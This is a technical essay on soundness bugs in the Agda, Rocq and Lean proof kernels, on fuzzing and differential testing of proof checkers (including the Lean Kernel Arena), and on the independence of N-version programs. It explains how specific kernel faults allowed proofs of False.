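After Roux asked whether anyone had tried the example in Agda, Dénès tried it on 6 January 2014. He defined a type `Box` whose constructor takes a function from the empty type to `Box`, and postulated that the type of such functions equals `Box`. He then wrote a function that unwraps a box, uses the postulate to convert the contents to a `Box`, and calls itself on the result. The function passed Agda's termination check and proved False. Thorsten Altenkirch replied that the postulate follows from univalence, so the fault lay in combining univalence with Agda's `rewrite`, the feature Dénès had used for the conversion. If the definition used an explicit substitution instead, it would no longer count as structurally recursive.

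In March 2014 Dénès found a corresponding problem for infinite data, such as endless streams. A definition of an infinite value may refer to itself if it produces a constructor first. Abel (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, translated the example into Agda. The translation satisfies this check by wrapping a value in a constructor of a type that allows infinite values, then uses an equality between propositions to relabel the result as a value of an ordinary empty type. Dénès (2014), in *Propositional extensionality*, took the successful translation as a sign of "more than just an implementation bug". It is weaker evidence about Agda than it looks, because Abel remarked that the mechanism it used for infinite data had never been sound.

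Agda's developers try out new ideas as extensions, and the extensions can interact. In *Agda's copatterns incompatible with initial algebras*, Traytel (2014) reported a proof of False that used only two extensions, copatterns and sized types. Copatterns let a user define an infinite object by what one can observe of it, for example a stream by its first element (the head) and the remaining stream. Sized types attach a bound to a type so that the termination checker can tell that an argument has become smaller. In this proof, his first in Agda, Traytel defined an object called `wit` whose head was computed from the head of `wit` itself. The definition is circular, and he had expected Agda to reject it.

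Traytel asked the developers whether the two extensions were supposed to work together. There was a separate reason to believe that definitions terminate under each extension, but neither reason covered the combination. The gap was in the rules, so a careful reimplementation of them would have had it too. It later turned out that the extensions were not both safe even separately. Pitts (2020), in *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)*, confirmed that sized types made Agda inconsistent even with `--safe`, the option meant to exclude unsound features.

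### What is on Rocq's list

Coq's critical-bugs list covers faults since version 8.0. The copy shipped with version 8.20 in 2024 has 56 entries.

| Where the fault was | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines, which compute to decide whether terms are equal | 19 | In a type with more than 256 constructors, two of them could count as the same |
| Universes | 7 | Set+2 became Set+1 |
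| Typing rules, including guard checking | 6 | Variable-numbering errors in the guard checker |
| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 | Guard checker against propositional extensionality |
| Module system | 5 | Universe constraints missing from compiled files |
| Primitive projections | 3 | Records became recursive without an update to the guard checker |
| Side effects, unsafe flags, loading compiled files | 3 | A report of assumptions omitted unsafe flags |
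| Not yet fixed, various parts | 6 | Memory corruption when evaluating ill-typed terms |
| Fixed, probably never exploitable | 1 | 31-bit arithmetic |

Soundness bugs seem most likely to be found in the conversion machines. Coq has three, and 15 of the 19 entries affect only the two fast ones, which compile terms to bytecode or to native code. Most of the 15 are ordinary programming errors such as buffer overflows. In one case, the native compiler translated the variable names `α` and `__U03b1_` to the same string, and the developers used the collision to identify True with False. The separate checker coqchk contains neither fast machine, so none of the 15 affected it.

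Modules have fewer entries, but one describes a universe error that arose when Coq saved a file. A module type is an interface, and checking that a module matches it can produce new universe constraints, for example that u is at most v. From version 8.2 to 8.4, Coq enforced such a constraint during the session but did not write it to the compiled file. Another file could then import the module and require that v be less than u. Coq would accept each file on its own, although no assignment of levels satisfies both constraints, which could allow Girard's paradox. The fault was in Coq's implementation, not its theory, and Enrico Tassi found it by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library.

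VulnCheck's 2026 advisory *Rocq Prover through universe checking state desynchronised after module close* describes a fault that is almost as simple. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module, and Rocq is supposed to switch it back on when the module closes. Rocq restored the main setting but not a copy held by the universe graph, so it reported that the check was on while the kernel accepted inconsistent universes. This made it possible to derive a contradiction using Hurkens' paradox.

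Very few of the 56 entries concern the theory. Of the six under "conflicts with axioms", three are wrong specifications or wrong code for floating-point numbers. The other three are conflicts between a rule of the logic and an axiom. In one of them, the axioms for real numbers contradicted impredicative `Set`, a rule that let a small data type quantify over all small data types, including itself. Geuvers, in *Classical Logic and Coq*, adapted Hurkens' paradox to derive False from a related principle, that every proposition comes with a program-readable answer to whether it is true. The developers resolved the conflict in 2004 by dropping the impredicative rule. Lean can derive Geuvers' principle from its axiom of choice without this contradiction because its data types were never impredicative.

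The list's risk ratings are of limited use against an adversary. According to many entries, nobody is likely to trigger the fault by chance. One entry rates the risk as "none" because an exploit needs a specially crafted file, but a malicious prover would create such a file.

A contributor to the Coq forum thread *What do you think of axioms?* suggested that old bugs might remain in template polymorphism (an early way to reuse one type at several universe levels), advanced uses of the guard condition, and strange uses of functors (modules that take other modules as input). The guess about the guard condition has held up well. Rocq's release notes for version 9.1, from September 2025, list three separate inconsistencies in guard checking, which are too recent to appear in the table. In one, the checker looked for bad calls only in the main argument of a recursive function.

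Version 9.2 fixed more bugs in March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a check that looked for functions that call themselves but ignored functions that call each other. It dates the fault to version 8.20, which came out in the same year as a relaxation of the guard checker for nested recursive functions, so the relaxation probably introduced it. Another VulnCheck advisory covers a function that passes itself to a second recursive function, which then calls it on an argument that is not smaller. This makes it possible to define a type equal to its own negation, as with `Bad`, but through a fault in the termination check instead of the positivity check. Both bugs came from checks missing in the code, and neither needed an axiom.

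### One question, two answers in Lean's kernel

Lean's designers hoped to avoid these problems with a smaller theory. Lean's kernel has no guard checker. It has only recursors, one basic recursion principle for each inductive type, and the elaborator translates recursive functions into them. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and primitive projections, which read a field directly out of a record, and some soundness bugs appeared. In 2026 all three additions caused problems. Hanson exploited the arithmetic with a malformed number, and Kumar's bug was in the nested types.

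Projections feature in two test files from the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many checkers on the same proofs. The simpler is Lean's test *proj-of-imax-prop*. In outline, it declares a record with one Boolean field and puts it in an oddly written universe:

```
structure ImaxProp : Sort (imax 1 0) where
  val : Bool

def ImaxAsProp : Prop := ImaxProp
```

Since `imax 1 0` is 0, and `Sort 0` is another name for `Prop`, this record is a proposition. Its two values, one holding true and the other false, are therefore equal by proof irrelevance, and the kernel should forbid reading the field. But although `imax 1 0` and 0 are the same level in the theory, the kernel did not simplify one to the other before checking whether to allow the projection. It therefore treated the record as ordinary data and allowed the field to be read. Under its other name, `ImaxAsProp`, the same type has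 its universe written as `Prop`, so the kernel applied proof irrelevance to it. Reading the field from both sides of the resulting equation gives true = false.

The other two cases take more work, and both start from a difference between definitional equality in the theory and the kernel's check for it. In the theory, definitional equality is transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The kernel tries only a limited set of steps and can fail to establish that A equals C. Lean's test *proj-of-stuck-prop* builds three such terms, each a function from Booleans to Booleans containing a proof that every descending chain of numbers from some starting point ends. The kernel matches A with B, and B with C, by proof irrelevance. It cannot match A with C directly because one contains a proof about chains starting at 1 and the other a proof about chains starting at 0, and proof irrelevance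 applies only to proofs of the same proposition.

Failing to find an equality is normally harmless, since the kernel just rejects something valid, but here a cache made it a problem. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal, including A, B and C. Before consulting the groups, it compared the terms' hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints, and gave up on the cache if they differed. Whether the kernel treated larger terms containing A and C as equal therefore depended on whether their hashes happened to collide. The hashes also depend on the names of temporary variables that the kernel creates. The test uses constants and padding chosen to make the hashes collide for the temporary variable `_kernel_fresh.0` but not for the concrete value that later replaces it.

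The test then defines a type, `Owner`, that has a Boolean field and whose universe reduces to `Prop` only if the kernel finds the two terms equal. When the kernel checks the general declaration, with the temporary variable in place, the hashes collide and `Owner` is a proposition. When it later checks a projection from a concrete instance, the hashes differ and the computation gets stuck. The kernel could not determine whether the stuck expression was `Prop` and assumed it was not. It therefore allowed the projection, and true = false follows as before.

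Either answer would have been safe if the kernel had used it consistently, and False is provable only because the kernel mixed the two. If the terms are equal, `Owner` is always a proposition and the projection is illegal; if they are not, the declaration fails. The Lean developers fixed both problems. The new cache does not depend on hashes or on the order of comparisons, and the kernel now allows a projection only after it has reduced the type's universe to a definite answer.

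Lean's test *rec-missing-ih* uses the same cache to corrupt a recursor. The kernel generates the recursor for an inductive type in several passes. One pass works out which arguments each case of a recursive definition receives, and a later pass writes the rules by which the recursor computes. If a constructor takes a value of the type being defined, its case also receives an induction hypothesis, which is the result already computed for that smaller value. In the test, the constructor `step` has an argument whose type reduces to the type being defined only when the hashes collide. The test is built so that they collide for the temporary variables of the earlier pass (numbers 3 and 9) but not for the temporary variable of the later one (number 14).

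The case for `step` therefore takes four arguments according to the recursor's type, including an induction hypothesis, but the rule supplies only three. The next argument takes the place of the missing hypothesis, where it has the wrong type. The test uses this mismatch to build a supposed proposition that computes to `Bool`. This proposition has two distinguishable proofs, true and false, which contradicts proof irrelevance.

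The official kernel accepted this file and *proj-of-stuck-prop* in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0, and in the nightly build of 1 August 2026. Replaying the exported proof of *rec-missing-ih* in one of these kernels did not expose the bug, because the kernel created the same temporary variables in the same order and generated the same broken recursor.

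## Fuzzing a proof checker with generated and mutated proofs

Lean's hash-collision tests took a detailed understanding of one cache to write. Fuzzing needs much less insight. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated or altered inputs and watches for failures. For a proof checker, the procedure is:

1. Collect seeds, usually valid proofs exported from a real library.
2. Generate new proofs, or mutate the seeds by changing small parts of them.
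3. Run the checker on each result, with a time limit.
4. Apply an oracle, a rule for deciding that the checker's answer was wrong.
5. Shrink any failing input until a person can understand it.
6. If the checker accepted something it shouldn't have, try to turn that into a proof of False.

The hard parts are producing inputs that reach the interesting code and recognising a wrong answer.

### Getting past the parser

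Random bytes almost never form a valid file, so the parser rejects them and the kernel never runs. Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) measured this effect on VerCors in *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*. VerCors is a deductive verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets the specification written alongside it. Their tool AValAnCHE feeds VerCors inputs from several generators, and they compared how much of VerCors' code each generator reached in five minutes.

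One generator altered bytes, guided by feedback about which code each input reached. It found no bugs, and its coverage barely grew, because the parser rejected most of its inputs. A generator that followed the grammar of the input language did much better. A third produced only well-typed programs. Its first program reached a large part of the code, but later ones added little. The bugs AValAnCHE found were mostly shallow, such as a crash on an empty `enum` and a parse error for C++ names containing only the letters u and l.

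A proof kernel rejects a term as soon as one argument has the wrong type, and a large random term will almost certainly contain such a mistake even if it follows the grammar. To avoid type errors, the generator would have to construct a term of a given type, which means finding a proof, since propositions are types. But even a well-typed term can't expose a soundness bug, because the kernel should accept it, so a bug hunter needs terms that are wrong in just one place.

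Mutating exported proofs is an easy way to get test proofs that are almost valid. A proof from Mathlib already uses nested types, projections and universe levels in realistic combinations. If the fuzzer changes one level or swaps one lemma for another, the rest still type-checks, and the kernel may do a lot of work before it reaches the error. The fuzzer should take the file format into account. Exported files refer to earlier terms by number, so replacing one valid number with another gives a new term, while flipping a random bit will often give a reference to a term that doesn't exist.

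### Recognising a wrong acceptance

Crashes are easy to detect, but a wrong acceptance looks just like a correct one. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) cites a collection of 301 bugs in the Rust compiler. In 22 of them, the type checker accepted a program it should have rejected. Existing fuzzers had found crashes in the compiler but none of these soundness bugs. AValAnCHE does not look for unsoundness either.

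One solution is to build inputs for which the right answer is known. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) describes STORM, a fuzzer that does this for SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. If one does, the formula is satisfiable. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is the dangerous answer, because a program verifier may treat it as proof that an error can't happen. STORM starts with an existing formula, picks values for its variables and works out which parts of the formula are true under those values. It then recombines the parts at random and negates any combination that comes out false. The chosen values satisfy the resulting formula, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is wrong.

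STORM tested seven solvers and found 29 such bugs in three of them. One of the bugs, in the solver Z3, needed only three conditions:

```
not B
not ((not A) and B)
A
```

Setting A to true and B to false satisfies all three, but one of Z3's simplification procedures led it to return "unsatisfiable". Z3 handled the equivalent formula "(not B) and A" correctly.

Solvers still call some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports one such formula, about finite sets, that every tested version of Z3 gets wrong. Solvers can be made to produce a proof with each "unsatisfiable" answer for a small checker to verify, but these checkers have soundness bugs too. The widely used checker drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads "not variable 010" as "not variable 8" instead of "not variable 10". It therefore accepted a proof that "variable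 8" contradicts "not variable 10".

For a proof assistant, the counterpart of STORM's method is to attach a proof to a goal that is known to be false:

```
theorem seed   : 2 + 2 = 4 := Eq.refl 4
theorem mutant : 2 + 2 = 5 := Eq.refl 4
```

The fuzzer makes this change in the exported file so that the elaborator can't catch it first. If the kernel accepts the mutant, that alone shows a soundness bug, without checking the mutant in a second checker. The fuzzer must leave every definition behind the goal unchanged and add no axioms, or it will keep rediscovering Rute's redefined plus sign. Most such mutants fail at the final comparison of 4 with 5, which tests very little, so it helps to mutate the proof as well.

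Anyone who writes a checker could use a shared collection of proofs that must fail. Hill asked on the Lean forum in March 2025 whether one existed (*Negative lean kernel tests*), and Chris Bailey pointed to a few examples in his own checker's test suite. Philipp's project, in which AI agents wrote verified checkers for solvers' proofs, had about 3,200 must-reject cases for proofs about Boolean formulas, including corrupted proofs and "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. Neither of the project's two checkers accepted any of them.

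Changes that preserve a file's meaning provide another oracle, because the checker should give the same verdict before and after. If a valid proof fails after such a change, the checker has a completeness bug, and if an invalid one passes, it has a soundness bug. Lean's `imax 1 0` bug was of the second kind. A fuzzer with no rules specific to projections could have found it by starting from the version written with `Sort 0`, which the kernel rejected, and replacing universe levels with equal ones.

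This oracle misses faults that affect both versions equally, so *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) adds a simulated attacker. It tests zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic proof that its output is correct. ARGUZZ first runs equivalent versions of a computation and compares the results. It then corrupts the machine during a run and checks whether the unmodified verifier still accepts the proof. In one such test, the verifier of a system called RISC Zero accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0. Across six systems, ARGUZZ found three soundness bugs and eight completeness bugs. The simulated attacker is much like an AI submitting proofs, since it controls everything except the checker.

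A fuzzer can also compare the results of independent checkers and flag each disagreement for investigation. This works best if one of the checkers has been proved correct.

### 64 million certificates

The most informative campaign so far targeted such a checker, a small one inside Linux. Linux lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF into the core of the operating system once a built-in verifier has established that they are safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs because it loses track of how variables relate to each other. The eBPF Certificate Framework, BCF, therefore lets the user supply a proof, called a certificate, of the condition that the verifier couldn't establish. Each certificate is a proof by contradiction that uses a set of 50 permitted rules. The checker is about 5,000 lines of C, and a soundness bug in it can let an unsafe program into the operating system.

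In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) wrote a replacement for BCF's checker and proved in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the safety condition holds. They also found 13 bugs in BCF's checker, some by fuzzing the two programs side by side.

The fuzzer started from 1,697 certificates smaller than 64 KiB and six captured from a running Linux kernel. It flipped bytes and replaced whole terms, steps and references to earlier terms. It also recorded which parts of BCF's code each certificate reached and used this to look for new paths. Four half-hour campaigns with four workers each processed about 64 million certificates, at roughly half a millisecond of worker time per certificate.

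The oracle compared the checkers on each step. If BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification. The team read each case to find out which. Comparing only final verdicts would have hidden many bugs, because a mutated certificate with one wrongly accepted step usually fails later for another reason. The team also compiled both programs with sanitizers, which add checks for memory errors and undefined arithmetic.

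| Part played by fuzzing | Bugs in BCF's checker |
|---|---|
| The only method that found the bug | Ignoring the order of joined bit strings; a crash while logging a rejected step |
| Found the bug, as did other methods | Rules for formulas that accept numbers; two rules that trust unchecked data and can crash |
| Found the bug again | Two sets of rewrite rules that ignore overflow |
| Not credited | Steps accepted without any check; reordering a term that other facts share; XOR rules that ignore later operands; wrong results for large shifts; a rule for constants that accepts lists; a write past the end of an array |

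Fuzzing alone exposed only one unsound rule, the one for joined bit strings. Joining the 8-bit numbers 1 and 0 gives 256, and joining them in the opposite order gives 1. BCF's checker sorted the two parts before comparing, which is valid for "A and B" but not for joined strings, so it accepted 256 = 1. The overlooked array error needs a term nested more than 64 levels deep, which mutations of ordinary certificates would rarely produce.

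Keel did not crash, hang, leak memory or trigger a sanitizer on any of the 64 million certificates. Its proof covers the logic, so the fuzzing mainly tests what the proof assumes, such as the correctness of the C compiler. The team examined only disagreements between the two checkers, so the comparison could not expose a mistake that both shared.

### Shrinking the input and reaching False

You can shrink an input that crashes a checker by deleting pieces for as long as the crash persists. This doesn't work for a wrongly accepted proof, because a deletion can make the proof valid, and then the checker should accept it. STORM instead reruns its generator with tighter size limits, so that each smaller formula is also satisfiable by construction. It reduced one failing input from 194 lines to 17. A fuzzer with a fixed false goal can use deletion safely, because every proof of that goal is invalid.

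*Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (Gross, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the Coq Bug Minimizer. The tool deletes everything after the failing line, then removes earlier definitions one at a time, working backwards. It also copies imported files into the main one and replaces proofs with `Admitted`, Coq's command for assuming a statement without proof. On more than 150 failures from Coq's automated tests, it succeeded about 75% of the time, and the result was on average a third of the original size. The tool was built for files that stopped compiling after a change to Coq, so it preserves an error message. Someone hunting for soundness bugs has no error message to preserve, and would also have to restrict the use of `Admitted`, since a proof of False that relies on an assumed lemma doesn't demonstrate a soundness bug.

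The last step usually takes human thought. One of BCF's overflow bugs was in a rule for comparing products of signed numbers:

```
y·a < x·a   becomes   y ≠ x  and  a ≠ 0  and  (y < x exactly when a > 0)
```

This rule is correct for ordinary integers. In 8-bit arithmetic, with y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product 64 · 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the left side is true. The right side is false because "64 < 0" is false but "2 > 0" is true, so the rule equates true with false. Cai and colleagues built a 13-step certificate around this one bad step, using only sound rules for the rest. The certificate never uses the assumption that the safety condition fails, so BCF's checker accepts it for any program.

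Some wrong acceptances can't be exploited by themselves. One of BCF's rules could conclude "not 3, or 3", which is meaningless, but no other rule could use it. Two other bugs are dangerous only in combination. A certificate that assumes x = y can use one to derive that the lists [x] and [y] are equal, and the other to derive that they are not. Apparently harmless faults are therefore worth recording.

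A wrong rejection can also help find a soundness bug. Donaldson (2026), a review of its author's work on fuzzing and formal methods, describes Equifuzz, which tests commercial tools that decide whether two hardware designs are equivalent. Equifuzz generates a complicated design that is known to match a trivial one. If the tool reports that they differ, its counterexample often contains the wrong value that it computed. The tester can then use the tool to try to prove that the design produces this value, and the proof often succeeds. The same method should work on a proof kernel that computes incorrectly. If the kernel rejects 2 + 2 = 4 because it calculated 5, it may accept 2 + 2 = 5.

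### A verified program on an unverified runtime

Fuzzing can also test the software that a proof assumes is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) tested lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the tests would not give up early because it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total.

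Fuzzing found no memory fault in the proved code. This is better evidence about Lean as a programming language than about the theorem, since the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and a program can return the wrong data without either. The fuzzers found two faults outside the proofs. One was in the archive parser, which had no proofs. It used the size given in a file's header without checking it, and tried to allocate exabytes of memory.

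The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24 bytes, leaving room for a header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The program could then read an almost unlimited amount of data into a 23-byte buffer. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean up to April 2026. Proof checkers written in Lean depend on the same runtime. Gopinathan did not use the overflow to get an invalid proof accepted, which would require a way to make a checker request an array of that size.

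### The kernels themselves, and what coverage measures

No published fuzzing campaign appears to have targeted the kernel of Lean, Rocq or Agda. The Lean kernel bugs of 2026 were found in other ways. For example, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) mentions three soundness issues that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI.

Carneiro argues against expecting much from testing a kernel, because tests work best on frequent, low-impact bugs, while soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error condition. This objection applies less to fuzzing than to hand-written tests, since a fuzzer can produce cases that nobody thought of, as it did with the joined bit strings. But a fuzzer is very unlikely to generate the carefully chosen constants in Lean's hash-collision tests. Rocq's fast conversion machines look like a better target, because they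 have a record of ordinary programming errors and their answers can be compared with those of a slower machine that should agree.

If somebody does fuzz a kernel and finds no bugs, the result will be hard to interpret because, as Donaldson points out, the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends on the target's reliability as well as the fuzzer's quality. People often report coverage, the share of the code that the inputs reached. Low coverage is informative because it shows that the fuzzer left much of the code untested. Coverage is also a reasonable way to compare generators, as Nauta and colleagues did.

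High coverage is much weaker evidence. Two of BCF's faulty XOR rules occur in 31,756 steps of genuine certificates, so ordinary use had run that code many times, but the fault appears only when an XOR has more than two operands. Also, many soundness bugs consist of a missing check. In the overflow example, the rule lacked a condition on the width of the numbers. A missing check has no line of code, so coverage can reach 100% without revealing it.

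A more direct measure is to plant faults on purpose and count how many the tests catch. When Philipp's project did this for one of its trusted parsers, the tests that AI agents had written, which had all passed before any faults were planted, missed 15 of 18 faults. Three of those 15 made the parser unsound, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". With 101 new tests, the suite caught all 18, though these were only the faults that someone had thought to plant.

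## Comparing independent checkers on the same proofs

Differential testing means giving the same input to several programs that should agree, and investigating every disagreement. The tester does not need to know the right answer in advance. Cai and colleagues did this with two small certificate checkers. Lean now has enough kernels for people to do it with whole proof checkers.

The usual second kernel is Chris Bailey's nanoda, a Rust program. Bailey (2024) announced in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* that it was up to date with Lean 4. By June 2025 an automatic job was running it on every new tagged version of Mathlib. Nanoda is a good defence against ordinary programming errors because its code is different from that of Lean's official kernel. For example, the official kernel had an arithmetic bug in 2022, and nanoda rejected the proof that exploited it.

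Version 4.33.1 of Lean, from August 2026, dealt with two more faults of this sort. According to Lean (2026), old versions of GMP, Lean's library for large numbers, have bugs that can produce wrong results in corner cases. A kernel that does arithmetic without GMP will catch these errors. The other fault was a counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could have used the resulting memory corruption to prove False, but not in nanoda, which does not use that runtime.

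### The Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. Its inputs are exported proofs in a JSON-based text format. Breitner (2026) explains in *Lean Kernel Arena* that a checker's author then has to worry only about whether a text file holds a good proof or a bad one, and can leave sandboxes, `.olean` files and hostile source code to other tools.

The arena has three classes of test. Must-reject tests are invalid proofs, and must-accept tests are valid ones, from one-line definitions to all of Mathlib. The rest are corner cases that have no expected answer and do not affect a checker's score.

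One of the must-reject tests, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, comes from a real bug. An exported proof lists the rules by which each recursor computes. A checker should derive these rules itself and compare them with the list, but a bug can make it compare the list with itself. In this test, the incorrect rule for natural numbers makes recursion on n + 1 always return the starting value. Since Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, m + (n + 1) then computes to m, which gives a proof that 1 + 1 = 1. The kernel's fast arithmetic on numerals still gives 2, so False follows. Nanoda, Bailey's checker, accepted this proof until the bug was fixed.

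A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it does not support, and the arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined. The arena ranks checkers by the number of invalid proofs they accept, then by the number of valid proofs they reject. It breaks any remaining ties first by how long they take to check Mathlib, placing checkers that can't finish it last, and then by the number of tests they decline.

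In February 2026 the arena had five checkers: the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two incomplete ones. An earlier snapshot, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* page, shows 49 must-reject tests. By late November there were 97, along with 150 must-accept tests and 30 tests without an expected answer. The arena had 36 entries by then. The languages now include COBOL, Fortran, x86-64 assembly and the typesetting system TeX.

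### A few rows of the table

These seven rows from the Lean Kernel Arena are in ranking order.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 63 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16 minutes |
| official, v4.35.0 | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 34 minutes |
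| overfull | TeX | 80 / 0 / 17 | 100 / 0 / 50 | did not finish |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | did not finish |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | did not finish |

The checker in the top row, nano-lean, has a perfect score and checks Mathlib about 32 times as fast as the official kernel, so using it as a second checker adds little time. The official kernel also has a perfect score, so nano-lean ranks higher only because it is faster, which is not evidence that it is sounder. Its speed comes from caches and shortcuts, which can introduce bugs, and two of the Lean exploits of August 2026 relied on a faulty cache.

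Overfull ranks above lean4lean, although it declined 67 tests that lean4lean attempted. Lean4lean rejected seven valid proofs, and wrongly rejecting a valid proof lowers a checker's rank more than declining a test does. Even a program that declined every test would rank above lean4lean. For someone worried about soundness, lean4lean is clearly the more useful of the two, because it rejected all 97 invalid proofs and can check Mathlib.

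A perfect score in the invalid column can overstate how well a checker detects invalid proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena's connection to nanoda can't distinguish a rejected proof from other kinds of failure and reports both as rejections. If nanoda crashed on an invalid proof, the arena would count the crash as a correct rejection.

Vow-lean-kernel declines whatever it doesn't support. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two invalid proofs.

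### Disagreement without a specification

When two checkers disagree, it may be unclear which is right. Developers of outside checkers have little to guide them except the behaviour of the official kernel. In February Breitner asked whether that kernel was itself the specification, including its oddities, such as the valid proofs it fails to accept.

On the arena's first day, Nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition, while the official kernel did not. James Hanson asked whether this mattered for soundness. Breitner agreed it was borderline, since nobody could use it to prove False, but thought checkers should probably agree on such things. Bailey added the missing check within the hour.

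The tests without an expected answer collect cases like this. The official kernel and nanoda give opposite verdicts on five of the 30. Nanoda accepts two that involve universe levels written with `imax`, and rejects two that involve projections from types that may or may not be propositions. None of the five is known to matter for soundness, but a fuzzer that compared the two kernels would keep reporting all of them unless someone programmed it to ignore them.

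Checkers can also agree and all be wrong. Three of the tests cover the gap in definitional equality that the faulty-cache exploits use. Most of the checkers accept A = B and B = C, but every checker that finishes rejects A = C when comparing the two directly, although they are equal in the theory.

Checkers also disagree on important proofs. One must-accept test is a 1.5 GB proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which describe fluid flow. The official kernel and nanoda accept it, and lean4lean rejects it. The arena counts the rejection as lean4lean's mistake, but a user who saw only two checkers disagree would have to trace the rejection to its cause to learn which one was wrong.

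A wrong acceptance is easier to settle. If Lean's logic is consistent and somebody can extend the disputed proof to a proof of False, the checker that accepts it is at fault, regardless of the specification. This is a practical reason to turn an exploit into a proof of False before reporting it.

### How independent the checkers are

Slides from June 2026 by Lean (2026) present nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn as independent kernels whose disagreements expose bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's descriptions suggest less independence. Carneiro based lean4lean directly on the official C++ code, so Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Nanobruijn is a fork of nanoda, meaning it began as a copy of nanoda's code. The main change, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, is in how it represents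 variables. It gives the same verdict as nanoda on all 30 tests with no expected answer, and it runs out of time on the same two. Sonanoda is another fork. Forks are common enough that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* advertises a new Rust kernel as "Not a nanoda fork".

The 36 entries represent far fewer than 36 independent checkers. Two are versions of the official kernel, and in each of three other pairs, the entries have the same version number and slightly different names. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua are written in Lean, Rust and assembly respectively, but they decline the same nine tests, so they probably share a design. Rewriting a checker in another language protects against faults in the first language's compiler and runtime, but it does little about a mistake in the algorithm if the new author copies that algorithm.

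A checker's runtime also affects its independence. Seven entries, including lean4lean, are written in Lean, and Carneiro concedes that there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent verifier. A fault like the counter overflow may affect all seven as well as the official kernel.

However, a checker's ancestry does not reliably predict which bugs it shares with the official kernel. The Lean project reports that nanoda also accepted the proof of False in which the official kernel mistook a proposition for ordinary data because a computation got stuck. Lean4lean, supposedly a near-copy of the official kernel, apparently did not have the bug. Nanoda did catch the bad proofs that exploited the faulty cache.

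All the checkers also share a test suite. Anyone can download the invalid proofs and change a checker until it rejects them. This is a good way to remove known bugs, but it makes the scores poor evidence about unknown ones. The remaining bugs are those that none of the tests cover, and several checkers may have the same ones.

### What happened with 27 independent programs

Engineers tried to improve reliability with independent programs long before Lean existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Because this is expensive, it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models make extra versions cheap.

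The case for the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, since a shared set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

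Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 that Version 8 failed on. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs.

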